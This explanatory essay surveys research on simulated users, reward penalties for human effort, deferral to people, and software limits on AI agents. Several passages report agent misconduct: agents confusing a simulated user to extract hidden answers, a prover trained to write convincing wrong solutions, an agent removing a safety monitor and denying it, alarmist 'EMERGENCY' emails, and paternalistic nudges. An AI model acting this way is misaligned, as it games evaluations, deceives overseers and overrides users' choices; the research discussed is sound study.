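*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference it makes to replace human users with simulated ones. It used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The agent was always GPT-5.2. In one condition, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, and in the others, 31 language models did.

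The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect the agent to fail about 22 tasks in 100, but with people it would fail about 36.

The agent appeared to perform better with most of the general-purpose models as users than with people. These models were polite, gave complete information early and rarely pushed back. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, which involved returning an air purifier, GPT-4o answered each request in full sentences and finished in three turns. The human customer typed fragments, wasn't sure which order it was and took eight turns.

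Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people gave success rates below the human rate. Zhou and colleagues think these models followed the task instructions poorly, so their lower rates don't mean they were more realistic.

The human customers were crowd workers playing a role, so they had a reason to finish that a real customer might not have. If real customers give up more easily, the true gap could be larger. The test has known faults in its tasks and scoring, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

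A reward for finished tasks may also teach an agent little about its users. τ-bench gives a reward only if the company's database ends up exactly as expected. People judged 70.6% of the unrewarded conversations successful, and 33% of the rewarded ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. They rated the agent's efficiency almost the same whether or not it had earned the reward.

Newer simulators behave more like people but still write too much. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users needed a median of 34 words to get across each part of their goal, 40% fewer than the closest simulator, which used about 57. At the typing speed of 37 words a minute that Cheng and colleagues assumed for their timestamps, a person would take 55 seconds to type 34 words and 92 seconds to type 57. A simulated user spends no effort on typing, so an agent can learn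 to expect answers that a person wouldn't bother to type.

### Training simulated users on real conversations

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, tried to build a more realistic simulated user from records of real customers talking to businesses in a mobile app. A language model first labelled each customer message with a score from 0 to 5 for how interested the customer seemed, where 0 was an empty reply from someone who had left. Training then had two stages. The simulator learned to imitate the real messages, and then practised whole conversations for this reward:

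- reward = 0.2 × correct format + 0.5 × same final interest as the real customer + 0.3 × similar rise and fall of interest along the way

In a test of the result, annotators saw pairs of conversations, one with a real customer and one with a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the customer, but only 49.5% of the time with TRACER, about the same as guessing. The table shows how often they gave some of the main reasons for judging a simulated customer non-human.

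| Reason | Three models without this training | After imitating real messages | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typos, fillers or other human imperfections | 94–99% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Too much information at once | 78–87% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Too cooperative | 81–86% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Out of character | 38–46% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Sentences too neat | 41–51% | 29.6% | 17.0% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation alone, but after that stage only about 12% of simulated customers gave the business their contact details, compared with 51% of real ones. After both stages, about 50% did. A simulated user can sound human while making quite different decisions from real users, and a developer who checked only the style would miss this.

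Excessive cooperation was the most persistent fault, and annotators still noticed it in more than a quarter of cases. It also matters most here, because an agent learns how much it can ask of people by seeing how readily simulated users comply. The conversations had at most 15 turns, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that TRACER behaves like someone who has been answering questions for hours.

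*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better simulated user leads to a better assistant. The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people write with them. People preferred the copy trained with a role-playing model to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, so that training had essentially no benefit for them. They preferred the copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58.1% of the time.

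Using a larger model for the role-playing didn't produce a significantly better assistant. Giving the role-playing model personalities, including an impatient one, helped on an automatic test but didn't close the gap. These were judgements of which answer people liked, and Suh and colleagues didn't measure how much work either assistant caused.

### Putting a price on the manager's time

A more realistic user still won't teach an agent to save people effort if the reward counts only the finished task. The direct remedy is to subtract a human effort cost, a number for the time, attention or work the agent demands:

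reward = task success − λ × human effort cost

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a unit of effort counts against success. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of choosing the right supplier if it asks the manager nothing, and a 90% chance if it asks three questions that take two minutes each. With effort measured in minutes, the expected rewards are:

- No questions: 0.60
- Three questions at λ = 0.02: 0.90 − 0.02 × 6 = 0.78
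- Three questions at λ = 0.08: 0.90 − 0.08 × 6 = 0.42

Asking is the better choice only when λ, the penalty per minute of the manager's time, is below 0.05. At 0.05 the two choices are equal, and a successful task is worth 20 minutes of the manager's time.

This calculation leaves out what happens when the agent gets it wrong. If the manager needs 30 minutes to sort out a bad choice, the expected effort is:

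- No questions: 0.4 × 30 = 12 minutes
- Three questions: 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 9 minutes

Asking now gives more success and less effort, so it scores higher at any λ. An effort penalty that counts questions but not the work mistakes cause can thus make an agent more of a burden, because it trains the agent to guess.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) divides the cost more finely. It charges for each period that a task stays unfinished (*w*), each search (*c*), each question sent (κ) and each answer the human gives (η):

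total cost = *w* × periods + *c* × searches + κ × questions + η × answers

The total for several tasks is the sum of these costs. Separating κ from η is useful because a question interrupts someone even if the agent withdraws it before they answer. For the manager, a developer could set κ very high at night and low in the morning. The agent would then wake the manager only if waiting would be costly enough, for instance when a supplier's offer expires at dawn.

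### Counting words and grading questions

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, measured effort by the number of tokens the user reads and writes. Their reward added a score for task success to a score for how engaging the conversation was, and then subtracted:

min(λ × tokens, 1)

The method judges a possible reply by simulating the next few turns of the conversation and scoring the outcome. A clarifying question may seem useless by itself but can receive a high reward because it prevents two rounds of corrections.

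Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model, with and without a prompt to ask questions. The table shows results for the version that kept practising with a simulated user during training. Each cell gives the task score, then the number of tokens the model wrote per conversation, in thousands.

| Task | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
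| Editing a document (similarity to the target text) | 32.2; 2.49 | 35.0; 2.18 | 36.8; 2.00 |
| Writing code (% passing tests) | 9.3; 1.59 | 11.0; 1.51 | 13.0; 1.31 |
| Solving hard maths problems (% correct) | 11.0; 3.40 | 12.5; 2.90 | 16.5; 2.37 |

The gains carried over to people in a study where 201 participants wrote documents with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM's users spent 10.4% less time than the original model's users and 15.6% less than the prompted model's users. Their satisfaction was 17.6% higher. This is good evidence that charging for human effort can save people time, though the study didn't separate the effect of the charge from that of the other parts of the reward.

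Counting tokens is a rough measure of effort. It treats a word the user types like a word the user reads, although typing at 37 words a minute takes about six and a half times as long as reading at 240. The charge is also capped at 1, so text beyond the cap doesn't increase it. If λ were set so that 2,500 tokens reached the cap, a report of 1,900 words and one of 10,000 would incur the same charge.

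In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) graded agents' questions by how much effort they required from the user. The agents worked on software problems and web research from deliberately vague requests, with GPT-5 Nano as the simulated user. A question was low effort if the full version of the request contained the answer, medium effort if the user had to think and then say "I don't know", and high effort if the user would have to look something up. Each medium-effort question reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 and each high-effort question by 0.5, while an agent that asked only low-effort questions received a bonus of 0.05.

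On the task of finding the faulty part of a program, training raised the agent's accuracy score from 38.6 to 56.3. The share of sessions that required little effort from the simulated user throughout rose from 43.7% to 75.6%, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5. When Sun and colleagues removed the effort reward but kept the others, that share was 37.8%. Rewarding success alone gave about the same accuracy (56.8), but only 42.5% of sessions were low effort. The agent could therefore learn to demand less effort from the simulated user without finding fewer faults.

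Real users found the agent harder to work with than its training had suggested. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work with the trained agent, its untrained version or GPT-5. Participants rated the trained agent 3.75 out of 5 overall, ahead of the untrained version (3.45) and close to GPT-5 (3.79), and said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases. But it asked more high-effort questions than either of the others, although such questions had stayed very rare in training. Some participants complained that the agent asked generic questions and went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

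Sun and colleagues blame this partly on the difference between simulated and real effort, which their definition of low effort helps explain. A simulated user can easily give any answer that is in the text it has been given, and the full software requests averaged 194 words. A person who wrote such a request last week may have to reread it or may have forgotten the detail. The scale's human designers therefore made the mistake of treating people as if they had a language model's access to text.

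### Agents that stop asking

An effort charge can also work too well. Sun and colleagues tested how their charges and bonus affected the number of questions:

| Reward | Questions per task | Good questions per task | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Charge only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Charge and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The share of good questions rose sharply, but the agent asked fewer than half as many good questions. Some of the missing questions may have been unnecessary, since an agent can ask four sensible questions when one would do. A developer who looked only at the last column would not notice the drop in number.

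In *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried the simple formula, subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's score each time it involved the user. They tested three weights for this penalty, and with each one, less user effort came with worse results. They argue that a single score at the end gives an agent too little information about which questions were wasteful.

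Their own method drops the general penalty for human effort. It first shows the agent examples of keeping track of what it has learned and planning what to ask. It then adds narrower penalties for turning to the user twice in a row without gathering information in between, and for failing a task before using all the allowed turns, which can happen when the agent uses too many tokens on thinking. In a game about working out a hidden function, a small model trained this way solved 54% of problems within two submissions to the user, compared with 41% for an earlier method. It involved the user in 21% of its actions rather than 38%.

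But that percentage can mislead, because it depends on how many other actions the agent takes. An agent that turns to the manager three times in ten actions scores 30%. If it adds five searches, it scores 20%, though the manager has just as much to do.

The models in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* asked too few questions, even though the questions they asked were useful. With a fixed number of questions, training improved their results by about 50 points. Both versions stopped early when they could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice that number. Learning to ask good questions doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model when another question is worth asking.

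Forcing an agent to ask questions doesn't solve the problem either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of users, required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question in every task. The completion rate didn't clearly improve on any of three sets of tasks, and it may have dropped on one, from 58% to 47%. The agent also took 8 to 13 more steps on average.

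A developer can adjust how much weight an agent gives to the user's time without any training. *LHAW* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was ready to answer, was busy but available, or should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. The less available the user was said to be, the more the agent gained from each question. This suggests that the model could already tell important questions from minor ones and needed to be told how available the user was.

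The number of questions isn't a good measure of how tired people get. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), people compared pairs of conversations. They said the one with more questions had the more burdensome questions in 90.8% of answers, but found it more tiring overall in only 62.5%. When both had the same number of questions, a score for whether the questions were worth asking predicted the more tiring conversation 73.6% of the time. Question length predicted it only 56.7% of the time, close to chance. An agent that asks the manager one pointless question may tire them more than one that asks two good ones.

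### Training for readers with little time

Penalizing length has a similar weakness, because short text can be hard to check. If the agent's whole report is "Choose supplier B", the manager can read it in a second but has no way to tell whether it is right.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trained a model to write solutions that others could check. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, judged whether the solutions were correct. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in one role and wrong solutions in another. The wrong solutions gave the verifier practice at spotting convincing mistakes.

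As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the deceptive prover's, so the same method can also produce errors that are harder to catch. OpenAI also found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to follow.

The verifier is an interesting stand-in for a busy reader because it misses mistakes as a result of being a weaker model, not because it was told to act confused. The four-slot memory that Wang and colleagues used to make models forget has the same advantage. But a small model's limits differ from a person's. It can read 10,000 words in moments without tiring, so a prover might learn to write long, repetitive solutions that the verifier accepts but that exhaust the manager.

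Maths problems also have known answers, so the trainer can see when the verifier is wrong, but there is no answer key for choosing the best supplier. The paper leaves training with few or no correct answers to future work. A year later, CollabLLM penalized models for how much users had to read, which required no answer key, but the penalty didn't distinguish clear pages from confusing ones. A developer could combine the two ideas by penalizing a model for the time a person takes to check its text, including opening sources and redoing sums. That would require timing real people on at least a sample of the texts.

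### Simulated users that report how tired they are

Simulated users may give overly favourable answers when asked how much effort a conversation took. Zhou and colleagues' survey included this question, along with others about the agent's efficiency and manner, and GPT-5.1 generally rated the experience more favourably than people did. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings by 18%. An agent trained on these ratings would overestimate how well it was treating people.

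A person who says that the fortieth question was tiring is reporting fatigue that has built up since the first. A simulated user has only the text of the conversation and has to guess how a person would feel, so its ratings of effort can be wrong even when it isn't being generous. It may guess well, but it may also have learned from millions of polite customer surveys that people usually rate their effort as "low".

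Telling simulated users to act tired or impatient doesn't solve this. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) represents impatience as insults, threats and demands to hurry up. An agent can learn from such a user to apologise and carry on, when a real user would have closed the window. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to show frustration after errors, among other human habits, the share of its messages with emotional language over 50 tasks fell from 1.3%, the same as for people, to 0.7%. Its overall resemblance to people also got worse.

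Agents can also learn to exploit a simulated user. In one of Yao and colleagues' tasks, agents learned to submit long answers that confused the model playing the user, and it then gave away hidden information or awarded points for wrong answers. One agent kept only about 15% of its training score when a different model played the user. If an effort charge depends on the user's own report, an agent might similarly find a phrase that makes a simulated user report feeling fine.

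A safer method is to let ordinary software keep count. If the agent asks a 60-word question and the user types a 34-word answer, the software can calculate:

- Reading: 60 ÷ 240 words a minute = 15 seconds
- Typing: 34 ÷ 37 words a minute ≈ 55 seconds
- Total: about 70 seconds

If the simulated manager has 30 minutes, the software ends the conversation after about 25 such questions, even if the model playing the manager would otherwise continue. An agent that has wasted its questions then fails the task, much as it would with a person. This limit still doesn't account for thinking time or the strain of switching between tasks, so developers would need records from real people to set the limits. Cheng and colleagues' training on elapsed time relied on human judgements for a similar reason.

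Such a setup would also help explain why an agent demands too much. Researchers could train one copy of an agent with simulated users who run out of time and another with simulated users who never do, then have real people work with both for a week. The copies would have the same speed and memory, so if the second asked for more of people's time, the difference would have come from its training and not from projecting its own capacities.

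## Rules and checks that state human limits

Besides training habits into an agent, a developer can write rules for how it should treat people, or build software that holds back a 2 a.m. message regardless of what the agent has learned. A written rule can cover situations nobody foresaw if the model applies it, while a software limit applies every time but covers only what the developer thought to measure.

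### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's main guidance is Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Comparing Claude with a human professional, Anthropic writes that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to take active steps to let people oversee its work. Anthropic also writes that stopping for human input can take a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as sending a question and continuing to work, or making choices that people can see and reverse. Claude should be especially careful before doing anything destructive.

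This is sensible advice about the order, which the manager's agent shouldn't place without approval, but it is less helpful about the rest of the night. An agent that keeps working until seven could produce far more than the manager can check that day, and the constitution has no figure for how much is too much. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, but leaves Claude to work out what such a friend would do at 2 a.m.

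OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date its first principles for agents to September 2025. The version that OpenAI (2025) published that October has several rules that bear on people's time:

| What the agent should do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|
| Agree with the user how much time and money a task may take | Whether the manager's reading counts as time |
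| Stop at a set time until someone renews its permission | How long the manager gets to answer |
| Avoid asking for confirmation of trivial steps, which could teach people to approve everything | How many requests are too many |
| Prefer actions that disrupt people little and are easy to reverse | Whether a message at night counts as a disruption |
| Put the key points first and give the details on request | How long the key points can be |

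OpenAI also suggests that software keep the agreement as a record, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time the agent may act, the maximum cost and any further details. There is no field for the earliest time the manager can be expected to reply, so a developer would have to add one or put it under further details. Similarly, in one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the approved response checks the budget, the hotel's location and the preference for non-stop flights, but not whether the flights leave time to sleep.

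The same version tells the model to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an "average, reasonable human being". This instruction covers what people want, but the idea would also work for what they can do. An agent that assumed average human capacities would not be using its own as the baseline, though it would still be wrong about anyone far from average.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and human agency includes strengthening their ability to understand and choose. Someone who has ten minutes to approve 10,000 words can't properly understand them or make a choice, so the deadline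 seems to go against both values, though a model has to infer this.

According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the revision also moved the rule about side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. This may change little in practice, since users could already agree to many side effects when they set a task. It would matter if a manager told an agent to email the staff at any hour, because the override would disturb the staff's sleep rather than the manager's.

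OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the revision, the company described an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models followed their developers' written guidance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Both models are old, and both companies have since rewritten the documents. An average over a whole document could also hide a complete failure on the few rules about people's time. OpenAI now has its own test suite, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) announced in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* seven months before the latest revision.

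In another example from the 2025 Spec, a user wants to clear out old promotional emails. The approved response is to archive the emails instead of deleting them, and to show a list before unsubscribing from anything. But a rule that exists only as text in the context window can disappear, as Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw did.

### Limits that software enforces

Quiet hours are the simplest limit outside the model. The agent can write a message at any time, but the software holds it until the recipient's morning, so the agent doesn't need to keep track of the recipient's time. The developer has to get the time zone right and decide how to handle deadlines in delayed messages. If a message written at night gives a manager ten minutes to reply, and the ten minutes start when the agent sends it, they will run out hours before it arrives. The software should start them when the manager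 opens the message.

Some messages can't wait, so most versions of the rule would need an exception. If the agent decides what is urgent, it may decide that everything is, as Mona did with its "EMERGENCY" emails to suppliers. The manager could instead define the exception in advance, for instance an offer worth more than $5,000 that expires before seven. Or the manager could allow the agent one urgent message a night, so that it has to choose which one to send.

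A cap on pending approvals limits how many decisions can wait for a person at once. When the cap is full, the agent has to stop asking, withdraw a less important request or do something that needs no approval. The effect on waiting times follows from a standard result about queues, called Little's law:

- average wait = average number waiting ÷ number cleared per day

Suppose the manager clears ten requests a day. With a cap of five, a request waits at most about half a day. Without a cap, requests from an agent that sends 24 a day would pile up like the code reviewer's backlog, and after five days a new one would wait a week. The manager decides at the same speed with the cap, but the agent has to do without some of the decisions, which is reasonable if most of them were trivial.

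An agent could meet a cap on requests by putting twenty actions into one. A cap on words partly prevents this. If the manager has 30 minutes a day for the agent and reads 240 words a minute, the software can let at most 7,200 words wait for the manager at any time. The supplier report alone would exceed that limit, so the agent would have to shorten it or ask the manager for an exception. But a cap on words also encourages the agent to leave out evidence, so someone should check what it cuts.

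### A rota that a prompt would let through

Working-time rules are well suited to software because many of them are sums. Suppose a café's agent has the instruction "make sure everyone gets enough rest", and proposes this week for one barista:

| Day | Shift | Rest before the next shift |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 14:00–22:00 | 9 hours |
| Tuesday | 7:00–15:00 | 16 hours |
| Wednesday | 7:00–15:00 | 21 hours |
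| Thursday | 12:00–20:00 | 11 hours |
| Friday | 7:00–15:00 | Weekend |

The plan looks considerate. It has 40 hours of work, no shift longer than eight hours and a free weekend. A model that reads it over could easily approve it, especially since people in cafés do often close one evening and open the next morning. A constraint checker doesn't judge the overall impression. For every pair of consecutive shifts, it tests the 11-hour daily rest that EU law requires:

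- start of next shift − end of last shift ≥ 11 hours
- Monday to Tuesday: 7:00 − 22:00 = 9 hours, so the plan fails

The software refuses to publish the rota and identifies the broken rule and the two shifts involved. The agent can then move Tuesday's shift to 9:00–17:00, which leaves 11 hours before it and 14 after. If nobody else can open the café at seven, no rota satisfies the rule, and the agent has to tell the owner that the café needs to open later or hire someone. Enough expected profit could outweigh an effort penalty like the ones used in training, but not this rule.

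The approved rota still isn't very restful. The barista has exactly 11 hours off between the Thursday and Friday shifts, and a commute of an hour each way leaves nine for dinner, a shower and sleep. An agent that treats all plans that pass the check as equally good can end up scheduling only the legal minimum of rest. The developer could add a preference for longer gaps, which the agent would follow where possible.

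The checker also can't account for anything missing from its data. If the agent arranges a 5 a.m. delivery and doesn't enter it as work, the rota passes even though the barista loses sleep. The data also leaves out midnight messages and a second job at another café. The most useful safeguard may therefore be to run every action that needs a person at a certain time through the checker, including deliveries and bookings as well as shifts.

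### Choosing which cases go to a person

Quiet hours and caps limit how much reaches the manager, but they don't determine which decisions are worth the manager's attention. A method called learning to defer can make that choice. For each case, the system estimates its own chance of being wrong and the person's, then sends the case to whichever is likely to do better. The total number of cases sent to the person is capped to reflect their capacity.

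For case *i*, let *cᵢ* be the cost of a mistake, *aᵢ* the agent's chance of making one, *hᵢ* the manager's chance and *tᵢ* the minutes the manager needs. Let *rᵢ* be 1 if the case goes to the manager and 0 if the agent decides. The system chooses the *rᵢ* to minimise the expected cost of mistakes:

- Σ *cᵢ* × [(1 − *rᵢ*) × *aᵢ* + *rᵢ* × *hᵢ*]
- subject to Σ *rᵢ* × *tᵢ* ≤ *T*, the minutes the manager has

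Sending a case to the manager therefore saves *cᵢ* × (*aᵢ* − *hᵢ*). With invented figures for one morning:

| Case | Cost of a mistake | Agent's error rate | Manager's error rate | Minutes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer paper | $100 | 2% | 2% | 2 | $0 |
| Disputed invoice | $2,000 | 20% | 5% | 5 | $300 |
| New supplier's contract | $10,000 | 10% | 4% | 20 | $600 |
| Large repeat order | $20,000 | 3% | 2% | 10 | $200 |

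A manager with 25 minutes should get the contract and the invoice, because reviewing them saves $900 in total. The agent keeps the largest order, since it handles that order nearly as reliably as the manager would. Under a rule that sends the manager everything above $15,000, the manager would have spent ten minutes to save $200.

This assumes that the manager is as good on the last case as on the first. A version that allows for fatigue makes *hᵢ* depend on how much work the person has already done. Suppose that the manager now has 35 minutes, and that the error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points for each minute already spent. After the contract and the invoice, the manager's error rate on the repeat order has risen from 2% to 3.25%, slightly worse than the agent's. Asking for approval at that point would do harm, even though the manager has time. If the repeat order comes first, followed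 by the contract and the invoice, the savings are:

- Repeat order: $20,000 × (3% − 2%) = $200
- Contract: $10,000 × (10% − 4.5%) = $550
- Invoice: $2,000 × (20% − 6.5%) = $270
- Total: $1,020, compared with $830 if the repeat order comes last

Once fatigue is in the model, the system has to choose the order of the cases as well as which ones to send.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves and colleagues, 2024) covers fraud detection with nine analysts, each of whom could take only a limited number of cases. Its method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives. The analysts were simulated, so their errors followed rules the researchers had chosen. A real company would need records of each person's decisions and whether they turned out to be right, and those records may never exist for a manager who picks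 a supplier twice a year.

### A paired test for fatigue

A developer who has written a rule about tired people needs to check whether the agent applies it, for example by giving it two versions of the same request. In both, a user asks the agent to plan the rest of the day, which includes checking a contract, answering some routine emails and driving two hours to a factory. In one version the user woke up an hour ago after a full night's sleep, and in the other the user has been awake for 20 hours. Everything else is identical, including the time of day and the deadline for the contract.

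Before running the test, the researchers list which parts of the plan should change and which should stay the same. The tired user should sleep before driving and leave the contract until later, or have someone else check it. The factory's address, the facts about the contract and the user's right to choose shouldn't change. The score subtracts unnecessary changes from necessary ones:

- score = share of "should change" items that changed properly − share of "should stay" items that changed

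An agent that makes four of five necessary changes but also alters one of five things it should have left alone scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. An agent that ignores fatigue scores 0. An agent that rewrites the whole plan whenever the word "tired" appears also scores 0, though it would score 1 if the test counted only the necessary changes.

Two more versions would make the test harder to pass by accident. In one, the user mentions getting up at four yesterday morning, and the agent has to work out how long the user has been awake. In the other, it is 3 a.m. and the user is a night nurse who woke at six in the evening. The nurse's plan should match the rested user's, apart from what is closed at night, but an agent that relies on the clock will tell the nurse to go to bed.

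No published benchmark seems to run this pair. Cheng and colleagues' TicToc has the closest design, but it tests whether an agent notices that information is out of date. *LHAW* varied how available the user was, but not what the user could safely do. *SpecEval* automatically turns written rules into test cases and has models judge the answers. Its method could produce many such pairs with little effort. People should still check a sample, because a judge that underestimates fatigue would approve bad plans from an agent that makes the same mistake.

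An agent that fails this test might know that the user is exhausted but consider only the deadline, so failing wouldn't show that it projects its own stamina onto people. A developer can fix the plan without knowing why the agent failed, but would need to know why to predict where else it will go wrong.

### When an agent assumes too little

An agent can also treat people as more fragile than they are. *Fortune* reported that Claude has told users to go to bed, though some of them may have had a good reason to be up. In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT that appear during long sessions, and users can close them and carry on. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

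A reminder based on session length doesn't require estimating how tired anyone is, so it avoids some of the worst mistakes. But it treats an hour of hard work the same as an hour of idle chat. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* commits the company to optimising for benefit to users and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site", and the reminders fit that aim. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures on whether people who see them stop.

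The argument from autonomy is that adults may decide how to spend their own nights. An agent sees only a small part of someone's life, and a person finishing a job application at 2 a.m. may have weighed the lost sleep against a deadline the agent has not been told about. The new Model Spec largely supports this argument. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". The model can point out what the person may have overlooked, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will later think as a decision they have already made.

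The welfare-based reply is that tired people are poor judges of how tired they are. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers to six hours or less in bed each night for two weeks. Their attention kept getting worse, while their own ratings of sleepiness rose only slightly after the first few days. If fatigue impairs the judgement a person uses to decide whether to continue, deferring to that decision does not fully respect the person. Someone who drives after 20 hours awake also endangers other people, who had no say in the decision.

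The two sides are closer in practice than in theory, because most of an agent's options fall between silence and refusal. Mentioning a concern once takes up a few seconds of a rested person's time. Repeating it is more intrusive, and refusing to help takes the decision away from them. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, the model should note briefly when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals and then respect the user's choice. Its example goes a little further. A user who is quitting tomorrow asks for a resignation letter, and in the approved response, the model pauses before writing it because the user had earlier made saving for a home a priority. Simply writing the letter counts as a violation. A user who has already thought about the money would find the pause patronising.

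Assumptions about the average person are most unfair to people who differ from the average. A night-shift nurse may work best from midnight to four, but an agent with standard quiet hours would hold its questions until the daytime, when the nurse is asleep. An ordinary eight-hour plan may look healthy but be impossible for someone with chronic fatigue. Someone who types with their eyes might type ten words a minute. A 50-word reply would then take five minutes, compared with 1.4 minutes at the typing speed that Cheng and colleagues assumed, and an agent with a short time limit would conclude that nobody was there.

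Other people need less protection than the average suggests. Some blind users listen to a screen reader at well above ordinary reading speed. At 400 words a minute, such a user would finish the supplier report in 25 minutes, not 42, and might resent an agent that insisted on a simplified version. The eye typist needs the agent to make an allowance that the screen-reader user needs it to avoid. These cases therefore weaken the welfare argument's usual conclusion as well as the autonomy argument's, that the agent should do nothing.

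### Asking people about their limits

An agent can learn a person's limits by asking. Asking when the manager is available takes perhaps 30 seconds, and the answer can apply for months. People can also describe habits that can't be predicted from averages, such as working best after the children are asleep. But asking everyone about their sleep, health and concentration before doing any work would be tiresome and rather intrusive, so an agent should probably start from a cautious default, make it visible and let the person change it.

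The October 2026 Spec, as described in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), has useful rules for handling the answer. The model should keep what a user has said apart from what it has inferred, and shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. If the manager writes "I'm up late tonight, send it over", the agent can send the report that night but shouldn't conclude that the manager works nights. A preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent may pay routine bills automatically but should check with the user if the bank details have changed.

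Answers also go out of date. Someone who said they were free every evening may have had a baby since then. The agent could ask again after a few months, or when the person stops replying at times when they used to reply.

Software could estimate fatigue without asking the person, using typing errors, slower replies, or data from a smartwatch or camera. This would identify some people who don't realise how tired they are. It would also collect information that can reveal illness, medication, pregnancy or a problem at home, and an employer could use that information to decide whom to promote. The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer emotions at work, but under its recitals, physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so the ban doesn't by itself stop an employer from monitoring tiredness. Data protection law still applies, with stricter rules for information about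 health.

An agent can reveal information to the wrong people even when the person shared it with the agent willingly. KIberblick reports an example from the Spec in which a user tells the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message to her colleagues. An agent that knows why the manager is tired could make the same mistake by apologising to a supplier for a delay "after a bad night".

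For most office work, the agent doesn't need data on how tired anyone is. If the manager sets the rule "no approvals before nine", the agent can schedule around it without being told whether the reason is insomnia, a late shift or a dislike of mornings. The case for monitoring is stronger in jobs where a tired person can kill someone, such as driving a lorry. Even there, a limit on driving hours protects people without using cameras to track drivers' eyes, although it misses the driver who slept badly before the shift.
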